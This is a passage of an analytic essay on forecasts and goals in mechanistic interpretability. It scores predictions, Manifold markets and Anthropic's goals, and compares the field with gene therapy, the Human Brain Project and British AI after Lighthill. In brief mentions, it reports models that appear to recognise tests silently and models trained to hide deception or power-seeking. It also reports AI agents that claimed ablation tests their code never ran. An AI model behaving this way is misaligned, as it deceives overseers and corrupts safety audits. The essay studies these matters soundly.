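| Make arbitrary edits that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

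Casper judged that the first three happened and the other seven did not, and the creator of the Manifold question agreed. The squared errors average 0.022, much better than the 0.21 from giving every item a probability of 30 per cent, the share that came true.

The score slightly overstates his skill. He had noted that earlier papers had already done the first three things on his list, and all ten predictions concern one paper by one team, so a single fact about Anthropic's plans could have settled several of them. He was also lucky, because his own probabilities gave only about a one in four chance that the more likely outcome would occur all ten times, if the items are treated as independent.

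Casper also scored the paper. He added 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracted *p* points for each thing it did not do. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. This score is the paper's 3 achievements minus the 3.74 he expected, which is the sum of his probabilities. A shortfall of that size could easily be due to chance, since his own probabilities implied a one in three chance that none of the seven harder things would happen. The score is therefore weak support for his suspicion that Anthropic's interpretability work was closer to "safety washing" than to practical safety research. His stronger point was that the paper did not compare its edits with those of any rival method. SAEs did poorly when other researchers later made such comparisons.

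The Manifold question gave the whole field another year to achieve at least eight of the ten, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Manifold's records show that traders at one point put the chance at 16 per cent. The creator resolved it as NO on 2 June 2025, after inviting anyone who disagreed to make their case. Reaching eight required at least five of the seven harder items, so the result does not show whether the field achieved none of them or as many as four.

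### Other forecasts on Manifold

The market question about deception tools stood at 48 per cent in 2025, with 17 traders. That figure applies to a loose reading of the question, since its creator would accept a definition of "deceptive" that covers as little as 40 per cent of what people normally mean by the word. The question also covers only deception.

Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* is a much busier question about language models, with 789 traders, and stood at 26 per cent in May 2026. The pattern must be one whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower does not count, because programmers could represent such facts decades ago. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, wrote the question to express his view that nobody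 would find such a pattern. He will decide the outcome by personal judgement, so traders are betting partly on how he will judge the evidence.

Manifold's question *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2*, about a 2019 OpenAI language model, is harder to use. It stood at 33 per cent in April 2026, with eight traders. Because the question is about a percentage, the 33 per cent could mean either that a third of the work is done or that there is a one-in-three chance of finishing it by 2055.

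Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs* has the best wording. For a YES, researchers must find at least ten parts of a large language model that each perform an understandable task, or find one and prove that there are no others. They must also show that the model uses the part. If the part sorts lists, reversing it should make the model sort backwards. A commenter doubted that such parts have clear boundaries, since many neurons may each contribute a little, and the creator replied that a badly tangled result would probably count as NO. Believers and doubters could probably agree on most cases under these rules. But ten working parts would be far from a complete account of the model, so even a YES would be weak evidence about ambitious interpretability.

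### A goal that Anthropic graded itself

One dated interpretability goal has reached its deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals no longer on the roadmap, includes one from February 2026 on assessing Claude's alignment. Anthropic aimed to be using interpretability by 1 October in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts of the goal and high confidence in the rest.

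On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. This shows that Anthropic used the tools, but not that they revealed anything behavioural tests had missed. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence, because the model's activations suggested that it recognised several tests without saying so. Anthropic probably met the interpretability clause, since "meaningful" is a low bar. It only partly met the whole goal, because it had also planned to attack its own safety arguments more thoroughly than it did.

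Another goal in the archive is much easier to score. Anthropic had promised an automated system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its safety filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic assessed its own work here too, but it had said in advance what it would compare the system with. A similar goal for interpretability might specify how many planted flaws auditors must find with access to a model's internals and miss without it. The October 2026 roadmap contains no interpretability goal.

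### The chance of meeting the 2027 goal

The estimates here are inferences from the audit results so far, and neither Anthropic nor Amodei has published any such figures.

On a loose reading, auditors with white-box tools must find more than half of a varied set of planted problems, do clearly better than the same auditors without the tools, and flag at most one clean model in ten. On a strict reading, they must find at least 80 per cent of the problems, including deception and power-seeking in models trained to hide them, and flag at most one clean model in a hundred. The tools must also catch at least half of what other methods miss. On both readings, someone must run the audit by the deadline and publish it within three months.

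| Reading | By 1 January 2027 | By 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3% | 30% |
| Strict | Under 1% | 3% |

The loose standard is within reach. In the comparison of 56 altered models, a fairly weak AI agent with white-box tools succeeded nearly half the time on the easiest models, and agents are improving quickly. However, better agents also learn more from ordinary conversation, which makes it harder to show that the tools add anything. Researchers would also have to test enough clean models to measure false alarms. The strict standard looks out of reach, mainly because white-box tools gave little or no help on models with the stronger training against confessing. A published audit that met the strict standard by the end of 2027 would show that the 3 per cent estimate was badly wrong.

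Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, has made the bolder prediction that people will "fully decode neural nets by 2028", according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The chance of this happening for a leading commercial model by the end of 2028 is perhaps 2 per cent. Gabriel Goh's replacement test would settle whether it had happened.

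### Verdicts on the main claims

For a claim with no date, "unmet" means only that it had not come true by December 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Olah: a whole network as readable code | Unmet | Nobody has replaced a large language model with a readable version |
| 2019, Olah: audits that reliably catch problems before release | Partly met | Audits find some problems, but not reliably |
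| 2020, Olah and colleagues: similar circuits in different networks | Untestable | Nobody set a threshold for "similar" |
| 2021 and 2022, Elhage and colleagues: reverse-engineered transformers and a list of every feature | Unmet | Nearly complete accounts cover only narrow behaviours |
| March 2023, Anthropic: a code review that finds dangers or guarantees safety | Partly met | It can find some dangers but guarantees nothing |
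| March 2023, Anthropic: a change of direction if other work looks better | Met | The interpretability team changed its priorities |
| May 2023, Olah: assurance that a model will never lie | Unmet | Tests could refute such an assurance but never establish it |
| July 2023, OpenAI: alignment of superintelligent AI in four years | Not yet due | July 2027 |
| December 2023, Kaplan: the code review is "tractable" | Untestable | No date or measure of progress |
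| 2024, Grosse: a safety case based on interpretability | Unmet | The sketch did not fully address sabotage |
| April 2025, Amodei: a brain scan for a wide range of problems | Unmet | No tool reliably covers the list |
| April 2025, Amodei: most problems by 2027 | Not yet due | January or December 2027 |
| April 2025, Amodei: reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | Not yet due | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2025, Amodei: scans as a key part of testing | Partly met | Interpretability informs assessments, but not as a reliable scan |
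| February 2026, Anthropic: signal beyond behavioural methods | Partly met | The tools added evidence, but other parts of the goal fell short |
| Ho: neural networks fully decoded | Not yet due | 2028 |
| December 2026, Lindsey: research likely to affect safety work | Not yet due | At once, or by June 2028 at the latest |

Only one of the six claims with deadlines has come due, so the field does not yet have a record of missed deadlines. The disappointment of 2025 and 2026 was mostly about hopes without deadlines. Anthropic's commitment to change course is the only claim clearly scored as met.

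### Missed goals and false statements

Anthropic's statement that it was aiming for reliable detection by the end of 2027 would have been false if the company was not really pursuing that goal, and the evidence for that would be its hiring and spending at the time. Pursuing the goal honestly and missing it would not make the statement false. Amodei's essay also claims that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability", which staff numbers and budgets from 2025 could confirm or refute.

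A failed prediction need not be dishonest either, since events with an 80 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in five. Breaking a commitment is more serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes roadmap items as "not hard commitments" but public goals that the company will grade openly. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so the arrangement depends on trust. He is right that outsiders have no way to hold the company to an interpretability target, but the wording at least makes clear that the target is not a guarantee.

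The clearest false statement came from outside the field. By May 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, which was untrue at the time.

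## What happened in other fields after ambitious goals were cut

Only one of interpretability's goals with a deadline has come due, and one case is too few to forecast from. We therefore use a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases for estimating how likely an outcome is. The five cases are fuel cells for buildings, gene therapy, the Human Brain Project, British AI research in the 1970s and an American military programme on explainable AI. In all five, people made ambitious promises that were scaled back at least five years ago. For each case, we ask why the goal shrank, what happened to public attention, funding and the research agenda, and where the field stood five to ten years later.

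### Fuel cells for homes

A stationary fuel cell converts natural gas or hydrogen into electricity and heat for a building without burning the fuel. Around 2000, manufacturers and energy companies hoped to replace the boilers in ordinary homes with fuel cells. Press attention peaked in 2001, when the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells of all kinds, compared with the 170 it had run on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997.

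Hopes then fell, mainly because the units cost too much and wore out too soon. Some projects failed for other reasons. In 2002 Siemens and several utilities gave up on a one-megawatt plant that combined a fuel cell with a small gas turbine, because nobody sold a turbine of the right size.

Funding and research held up much better than press coverage. The European Union assigned an extra €2.8 billion to hydrogen and fuel cells for 2005 to 2015, though this also covered uses other than heating buildings. Press coverage peaked in 2001 and one-off conferences in 2002, while regular conference series continued. After the disappointment, the broad reasons for wanting the technology remained, as did the organisations that had formed around it.

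However, Konrad and colleagues found changes that the total does not show, in the pace and direction of the work and in the mix of organisations doing it. How strongly an organisation reacted depended on how the technology fitted its strategy, how much it needed outside approval, and its role in the wider industry. For example, a boiler manufacturer can drop fuel cells and keep selling boilers, whereas a start-up with no other product has to persuade its investors to wait.

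Ten years after the peak, the field had survived, but its home units had not replaced boilers. Japanese companies were selling subsidised units, and most European units were still in trials.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often carried by a modified virus. In the 1990s its supporters expected it to cure inherited diseases and eventually many common ones. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after a severe immune reaction to the virus. American regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials. Three years later, doctors in France found that two patients in another trial had developed leukaemia, and several trials stopped.

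Public attention turned from cures to safety, but governments did not abandon gene therapy. Brown describes a British policy paper that promised £10 million over three years to revive research, six months after trials were suspended because of the leukaemia cases. The paper suggested that clinical licences might come within five to ten years, and critics called it far too optimistic.

The forecast came true as worded. The paper appeared in 2003, and in 2012 the European Union licensed its first gene therapy, Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. But Glybera cost about a million euros per patient, hardly anybody bought it, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017. Judging the forecast only by its wording would miss how little the first licence did for patients.

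*Science, Journalism, and the Hype Cycle*, in Discover, sums up the history of gene therapy as wild expectations in the 1990s, a crash and then a return. The return took more than ten years. In 2009, ten years after the crash, gene therapy had some encouraging trials but no licensed product in Europe or the United States. Researchers had meanwhile worked on safer viruses and concentrated on diseases caused by a single faulty gene.

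By then, the larger promise had shifted to other methods. Caulfield, a Canadian scholar of health law, describes a genetic revolution that is always just around the corner, expected first from gene therapy, then from genes that strongly predict disease, and then from personalised medicine. The broad promise can therefore keep attracting money after the method that first justified it has disappointed people, and that money may go to different researchers.

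### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said scientists could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each planned to cost about €1 billion over a decade. The plan was to combine what scientists knew about neurons and simulate the whole brain on supercomputers.

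Several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission in July 2014. They objected that the project was too narrow and badly run, and that its leaders had pushed research on thinking and behaviour out of the core programme. Many neuroscientists also thought simulating the whole brain was premature, since nobody knew enough about the parts. A mediation panel largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project replaced its small executive committee, brought back research on cognition and gave more weight to shared tools, such as a detailed brain atlas and computing services.

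The dispute received wide coverage, but funding continued because the Commission had already committed to a ten-year programme. By its end in 2023, the project had cost about €607 million, roughly 60 per cent of the original plan, and the EU had paid €406 million of that. The shared tools continue under the name EBRAINS, with a further €38 million for 2024 to 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with an average of about €61 million for the project.

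Nine years after the letter, the research community had a useful product but no simulated human brain. Funding fell when the programme ended, not when its goal changed. A forecaster who looked only at the first two years would have concluded that changing the goal did no harm.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In 1971 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI research. He was an expert on fluids with no background in AI, and he spent 39 working days on the task. His report appeared in 1973.

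Lighthill divided AI into three parts: automation for practical purposes, the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to bridge the other two. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he accepted that factory automation had brought tangible gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology. He was far more dismissive of research on AI for its own sake. He praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

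Part of Lighthill's technical case still looks sound. Many AI programs of the time searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grew so fast that a more powerful computer hardly helped. But his conclusion may not have been entirely his own. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses archives to show that the Council had steered the apparently independent report beforehand. Agar also traces the criticism to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

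John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, thought this principle ruled out too much. McCarthy (1990) recalls telling Lighthill in a debate at the Royal Institution that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy says other specialists in fluids went on to make considerable advances. This is only McCarthy's side of the quarrel, but it shows how judging a difficult science by its practical results can lead people to dismiss it while it is still making progress.

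The BBC broadcast the debate, so the criticism reached a large audience. How much damage followed is less certain. Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but then lists two English universities, Essex and Sussex, where it continued, along with Edinburgh in Scotland. The preface to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) refers more carefully to "perceived dormancy". It draws on documents and 25 interviews, mostly about how AI specialists see their field's past and future. Together, these sources suggest that AI research contracted severely but continued in a few groups.

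In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he was defending his own work. A review from that October, held in the same archive, is evidence against him. It recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which a flourishing department would be less likely to need. One of the reviewers, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so the advice did not come from an old opponent.

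Large-scale funding for British AI returned in 1983, ten years after the report. It came through the Alvey Programme, which Britain set up after Japan announced an ambitious plan for new computers. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), an account by one of Alvey's evaluators, puts the programme's cost at £350 million, or about £940 million in 2018 money. That paid for advanced information technology in general, including microchips and software engineering, although histories sometimes treat the whole amount as AI funding. The AI work was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems" rather than AI. It was less ambitious than earlier British AI research and aimed mainly at practical programs that applied expert knowledge.

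### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to develop methods that would let people understand AI systems, and trust them to the right degree, without making the systems much less accurate. The work covered many kinds of explanation, such as highlighting the part of an image that led to a decision, and most of it did not trace a network's computations.

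In 2021, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and several colleagues published a retrospective, *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*. They reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but the effort of working through them could make people do worse at the task. Their broadest conclusion was that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations.

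This case fits the reference class poorly. DARPA's programmes normally end after a few years, so the funding did not stop because the results were disappointing. The programme also had little public attention to lose. The teams left behind a collection of software, and research on explaining AI kept growing elsewhere, much of it at AI companies with their own reasons for doing it. Five years later, the problem is still unsolved and more people are working on it. The case is mainly evidence that a field can keep growing after a programme ends without achieving its largest aim.

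### Why some fields cope with disappointment

Every case involved plenty of technical failure, so that alone does not explain these outcomes. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which are ceramics that carry electricity without resistance and need less cooling than older superconductors. After their discovery in 1986, people expected levitating trains and power lines with no losses, but the ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire.

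The three hypes followed very different patterns. Van Lente and colleagues concluded that a field's ability to cope depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another. When a project fails but people still believe in the technology and care about the problem, other projects can take its place. If the technology's reputation rests on one project, it is likely to collapse when that project fails. This fits the difference between gene therapy, which had many trials in several countries, and British xenotransplantation, where Novartis's withdrawal from a single company caused most of the damage. The comparison was only a first step towards a theory, and three cases can't show how often each pattern occurs.

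The historical cases suggest four conditions that may matter more directly. The table adds xenotransplantation, a field that did collapse. The table's entries are judgements about the years just after each setback.

| Case | Useful product along the way | Several independent funders | Problem still urgent | Strong rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells for buildings | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
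| Gene therapy | Little | Yes | Yes | Not for many rare diseases |
| Human Brain Project | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| British AI | Yes | No | Not until about 1982 | Partly |
| DARPA's explainable AI | Yes | Yes, outside DARPA | Yes | Partly |
| British xenotransplantation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The parts of a field that produce something useful are more likely to survive. The brain atlas outlived the plan to simulate a brain, and even Lighthill exempted the practical uses of AI from his criticism. But a product may not be necessary, since gene therapy lasted more than a decade with almost nothing to sell in Europe or America. Patients with fatal inherited diseases still needed treatment, and often no other method was in sight.

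The number of funders seems to matter more for survival. British AI and British xenotransplantation, the two fields that suffered most, each depended heavily on one source of money. The Human Brain Project also had one dominant funder but avoided a sudden collapse, probably because the Commission had made a long commitment. *Technological hype and disappointment* similarly found that stable institutions and long-term commitments protected parts of the hydrogen field. Having several funders helps only if they decide independently, because donors who all rely on the same adviser may leave together.

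People keep looking for solutions to an urgent problem, but they don't necessarily stick with any particular one. The organ shortage was as serious after Imutran's failure as before, but much of the hope moved to stem cells. Something similar happened to fuel cells in cars. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) describes how governments had to adapt as expectations for battery-electric vehicles rose. A driver who wants a clean car can buy either kind, so each advance in batteries weakened the case for fuel cells. Bakker and Budde report that people in the hydrogen field felt their own earlier overpromising was now hurting them, which would have made it harder to defend fuel cells against batteries.

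These explanations are plausible but easy to overfit. Four conditions with two possible answers each can combine in 16 ways, but there are only six cases. Someone who started with a different theory, such as the importance of a charismatic leader, could probably have found support for it in the same table.

### Turning five cases into base rates

A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. With only five cases the raw share is a bad forecast, because an outcome that happened in all of them would get a probability of 100 per cent. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme estimate. If an outcome happened in *k* of *n* cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

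(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The formula above assumes that, before we look at any cases, every underlying rate *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing the outcome in *k* of *n* cases is proportional to *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging all the possible rates, each weighted by that chance, gives the formula. Adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one with the outcome and one without, gives the same answer.

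Organised research continued in all five cases, so *k* and *n* are both 5, and the estimate is 6/7, or 86 per cent. Five cases are limited evidence, however. If the true rate were only 70 per cent, research would still continue in all five cases about one time in six.

The same method gives rough rates for other outcomes. The rates cover the ten years after each setback unless the table states otherwise, though only five years have passed for DARPA's programme.

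| Outcome | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Organised research continued | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| The field achieved its original goal | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| The main funder ended or sharply cut its support within two years | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| A government body provided new money for the field | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The two cases of lost support are British AI and DARPA's programme. If we leave out DARPA's programme because it ended on schedule, the count is 1 of 4 and the estimate falls to 33 per cent. The last row also leaves it out, because its ten years are not over and it cannot yet be counted as a failure. The amounts counted as new money range from £10 million for gene therapy to Alvey's £350 million, most of which went to other subjects. The row therefore supports a forecast that some public funding will return, but not a forecast of how much.

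The estimate for the original goal needs the most care. None of the five fields achieved its original goal in time, so the 14 per cent comes entirely from the imaginary success that the formula adds, and it mostly reflects how few cases there are. Someone who knows something about the technical obstacles would often have good reason to choose a lower figure.

### Limits of the method

Published case studies favour fields that survived, and the first row of the table is most exposed to this bias. Adding xenotransplantation as a failure makes the count 5 of 6 and lowers the estimate from 86 to 75 per cent. If five such failures were missing from the published record, the count would be 5 of 10 and the estimate 50 per cent. Nobody knows how many cases are missing, so the estimated chance of survival is roughly 50 to 86 per cent before considering anything specific to interpretability.

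Even xenotransplantation is hard to classify, because surgeons transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a patient in 2022 and pig kidneys into others soon afterwards. Whether a field counts as dead can therefore depend on whether it is judged after ten years or twenty-five. Gene therapy would also have looked more successful over a longer period, since most of its successful products came after 2009.

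The five cases had different causes, although Laplace's rule treats them as repeated trials of the same process. A patient's death set back gene therapy, critics forced the change in the Human Brain Project, and a funder commissioned the report that damaged British AI. Unlike the leading teams in all five cases, two leading interpretability teams have publicly chosen a smaller goal themselves. That might make interpretability's change less disruptive, but also harder for outsiders to dismiss as the work of rivals.

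Finally, none of these fields was part of an investment boom comparable to the one in AI. Interpretability research costs little compared with training models, so the boom could keep it funded through a disappointment that would have ruined a poorer field. But if the boom ended, companies that needed to save money could cut the research even if it had not failed. We cannot tell from the historical cases which effect would be larger.

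### Which cases are most like interpretability

A case deserves more weight if its goal, the reason for the cut and its source of funding all resemble interpretability's. The cases below run from most to least similar on these three points.

1. The Human Brain Project
2. British AI after the Lighthill report
3. DARPA's explainable AI programme
4. Gene therapy
5. Stationary fuel cells

The Human Brain Project, like mechanistic interpretability, set out to give a complete account of a large network, and critics of both doubted that knowing the parts would add up to understanding the whole. The project ended up making tools that were useful without the complete account, much as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams now hope to do. The main difference is that the project had a ten-year commitment of public money, whereas an AI company can change its research budget at any time.

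British AI ranks second because the argument for cutting it resembles the one made in interpretability. Lighthill wanted research to stay close to practical problems, and the pragmatic interpretability teams now judge their work by a similar standard. In both cases, the applied work kept its support while the ambitious core lost it. But interpretability's critics include the people who had pursued the ambitious goal, and they still want to do the research. Lighthill was an outsider, and the Council had its own reasons.

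We put DARPA's programme third because we want to forecast how a field responds to a reduced goal, and DARPA never really reduced one. The programme had a fixed term, and its methods mostly aimed to help users with particular decisions. Someone could still reasonably put it first, because its subject is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. Gene therapy and fuel cells have the best evidence about long recoveries, but both fields were trying to make products, and success is easier to measure for products. We can check whether a patient recovers, or what a home heating unit costs and how long it lasts. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a neural network is good enough, so a recovery in interpretability may be harder to prove.

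The ranking affects the estimates less than one might expect. With only the first two cases, the estimated chance that the main funder will make a sharp cut within two years is 2/4, or 50 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for all five. The estimated chance of survival is 3/4, or 75 per cent. The estimated chance of achieving the original goal rises from 14 to 25 per cent, but this is not good news for ambitious interpretability. Neither of the two cases achieved its original goal, and the estimate rises only because the imaginary cases count for more when there are fewer real ones.

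## What to expect of research agendas

If the historical cases are a guide, interpretability research will continue even though its goals are now more modest. The cases are less useful for predicting what researchers will work on. Many researchers in the field are on neither of the teams that changed course, so a new goal affects their work indirectly, through the tools they can download, the projects mentors offer and the comparisons reviewers expect.

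### How a new goal reaches a student

The head of a team can change its agenda within weeks by approving some projects and refusing others. The change can then spread to other researchers through released tools, as the Jacobian lens shows. Lindsey's team introduced this method for reading unspoken words from activations in 2026. Kola Ayonrinde then improved it with Lindsey through the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work with the company's staff. According to Anthropic, they released their code, the finished lenses and an interactive demonstration. In another project from the programme, Shone and Dunlap used the lens's readouts to help choose neurons for safety work. A student can now start a project with a working tool without having read about Anthropic's priorities.

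Some of the influence comes from direct advice. Nanda and colleagues told readers that studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, was a much easier way to have a large impact than studying sparse autoencoders. They also said they hold projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard. They often advise newcomers to pick a tentative task, explore it for a few days and then reconsider. A supervisor who agrees will set different first projects from those of 2021, when Anthropic's team was studying two-layer models.

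Benchmarks also influence which methods people choose. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent method using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain some of the gap. But a student who sees only the ranking will probably start with the simpler method.

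Not all fellowships push towards quick results. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has advertised places at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that wants people with a strong mathematical background to help explain networks' behaviour mechanistically. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay from the Iliad Fellowship, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) asks what exactly counts as a circuit and argues that the field's confusion about this is the main problem to solve. Work on that question is unlikely to produce useful results within 18 months. Even Anthropic's fellows have worked on SAEs and neurons as well as on the lens. Nobody appears to have counted topics across fellowship programmes, so these examples show that topics vary but not how common each one is.

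### What researchers have counted

The best series of numbers comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has run at two large machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The 2026 deadline fell five months after Google DeepMind's team announced its change of goal, so the announcement did not discourage people from working on the subject.

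Some of the growth may come from AI tools that make papers easier to write. Single-author papers rose from 9 to 24 per cent of submissions, or from about 13 papers to about 190. Submissions with more than one author still grew more than fourfold, from about 130 to about 610. Single-author papers were therefore not the main cause of the growth, though teams also use AI tools.

Main conference papers are much scarcer. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted about 100 on mechanistic interpretability at five leading conferences in 2025, a 3.7-fold rise but only half a per cent of the 19,800 papers accepted. They suggest there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. This projection deserves some caution, because when they tested their method for spotting topics about to surge, only 27 per cent of the topics it flagged did surge.

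Neither count separates SAEs from probes or ambitious work from pragmatic work. Searching for the field's name does not solve the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that many researchers in the area may not know the term, and that searches for it often return papers unrelated to interpreting neural networks. Reviews based on reading and classifying papers are more reliable but cover narrower subjects. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) classified 140 mechanistic papers on how language models handle syntax and found more than 80 methods.

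| Topic | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues | A count for each year |
| Probes | With behavioural tests, the most frequent methods in the papers that *The Grammar of Transformers* classified | A count beyond syntax |
| Tools that turn activations into text | Individual projects, such as Anthropic's | Any count |
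| Reasoning models | Khanbayov and Kurban flag reasoning as a topic to watch across AI | Any count within interpretability |

SAE research has evidently continued since Google DeepMind decided to cut back on it. Many of the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss date from 2026 and apply SAEs to tasks such as multilingual document search and speech analysis. One likely reason is that large laboratories released their trained SAEs, so university groups can use ones they could not have afforded to train. A method can therefore become more common elsewhere even after the leading companies cut back on it.

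There is even less evidence about staff. The estimate of 100 to 200 full-time people in reverse engineering dates from 2025. Shallow Review lists a paper that Lindsey and Nanda both worked on among the work the estimate covers, so the estimate may include people who have since changed priorities. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's post, moved to Anthropic in 2026, but both teams had turned towards pragmatic work, so his move hardly altered the balance between the two approaches. Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI, is now at Goodfire, where he argues for ambitious research. Two moves are too few to show a trend, and no public record tracks the rest. If somebody collected job advertisements, they would probably show a change sooner than papers do.

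### Testing the first two predictions

The first prediction made earlier was that groups that give up on complete understanding will replace it with a narrower goal. It hasn't been tested yet, because no team besides Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's is known to have announced such a change, so the probability stays at 90 per cent.

There is more evidence on the second prediction, that the name "mechanistic interpretability" will stretch to cover the new work. In its call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anything that would "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A probe meets that description even if it explains no mechanism. The call for the next edition, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, also welcomed applications and evaluations. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno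 proposed a programme that would encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so both had a place at an event that kept the old name.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, divides the field into six orientations, including one in which models report on themselves and another in which AI systems do the research. It also covers methods for tracing an output to the training data. One of these looks for word-for-word matches, which could be done without examining the model's internals.

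This supports the prediction but doesn't quite fit the theory behind it. The sociologists' account suggests that a field broadens what its name covers after a promise fails, to protect what it has built. But the workshop's broad call went out in August 2025, nearly four months before Google DeepMind's post, so the name was already broad. That probably made the change of goal easier, since nobody had to leave the community to make it. The chance that the name will cover the new work through 2028 now looks closer to 90 per cent than to the original 80. A separate conference for pragmatic interpretability, with its own funders, would be the first sign that this estimate is too high.

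### Cheap labour and scarce checking

AI agents could change the pattern by making ambitious work feasible. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used AI to explain neurons and found only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. His recent estimate of 90 per cent uses different models and a different standard, so the figures aren't directly comparable. He now expects researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", and Shone and Dunlap already let a Claude agent choose some of the neurons they studied.

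Cheap labour helps more with describing the parts of a model than with working out how they interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two million neurons and an agent can describe each one for a cent. Describing them all would cost $20,000, which even a small research group might afford. But there are about two trillion pairs of neurons, and checking every pair at the same price would cost $20 billion. Most pairs surely don't matter, but researchers need a reliable way to tell which ones do, and there are far more possible groups of three or more neurons than there are pairs.

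The results also have to be right. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that reported testing a component by removing it, although their code showed they had not. The speaker argues that automation will not advance interpretability unless people also automate some of the evaluation, and that nobody yet has the tools to check the automated evaluators.

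The workshop has already seen some of this. In 2026, its chairs used automatic screening and a human check to reject 59 of the 801 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. AI reviewers may not help. For 24 papers with heavily AI-generated text, Arditi and colleagues found that reviews a detector classified as AI-written gave scores 1.38 points higher on average than reviews of the same papers that it classified as human-written. The detector measures only writing style, so a flagged paper may still contain careful research, but a reviewer that favors AI-generated text is a poor check on automated science.

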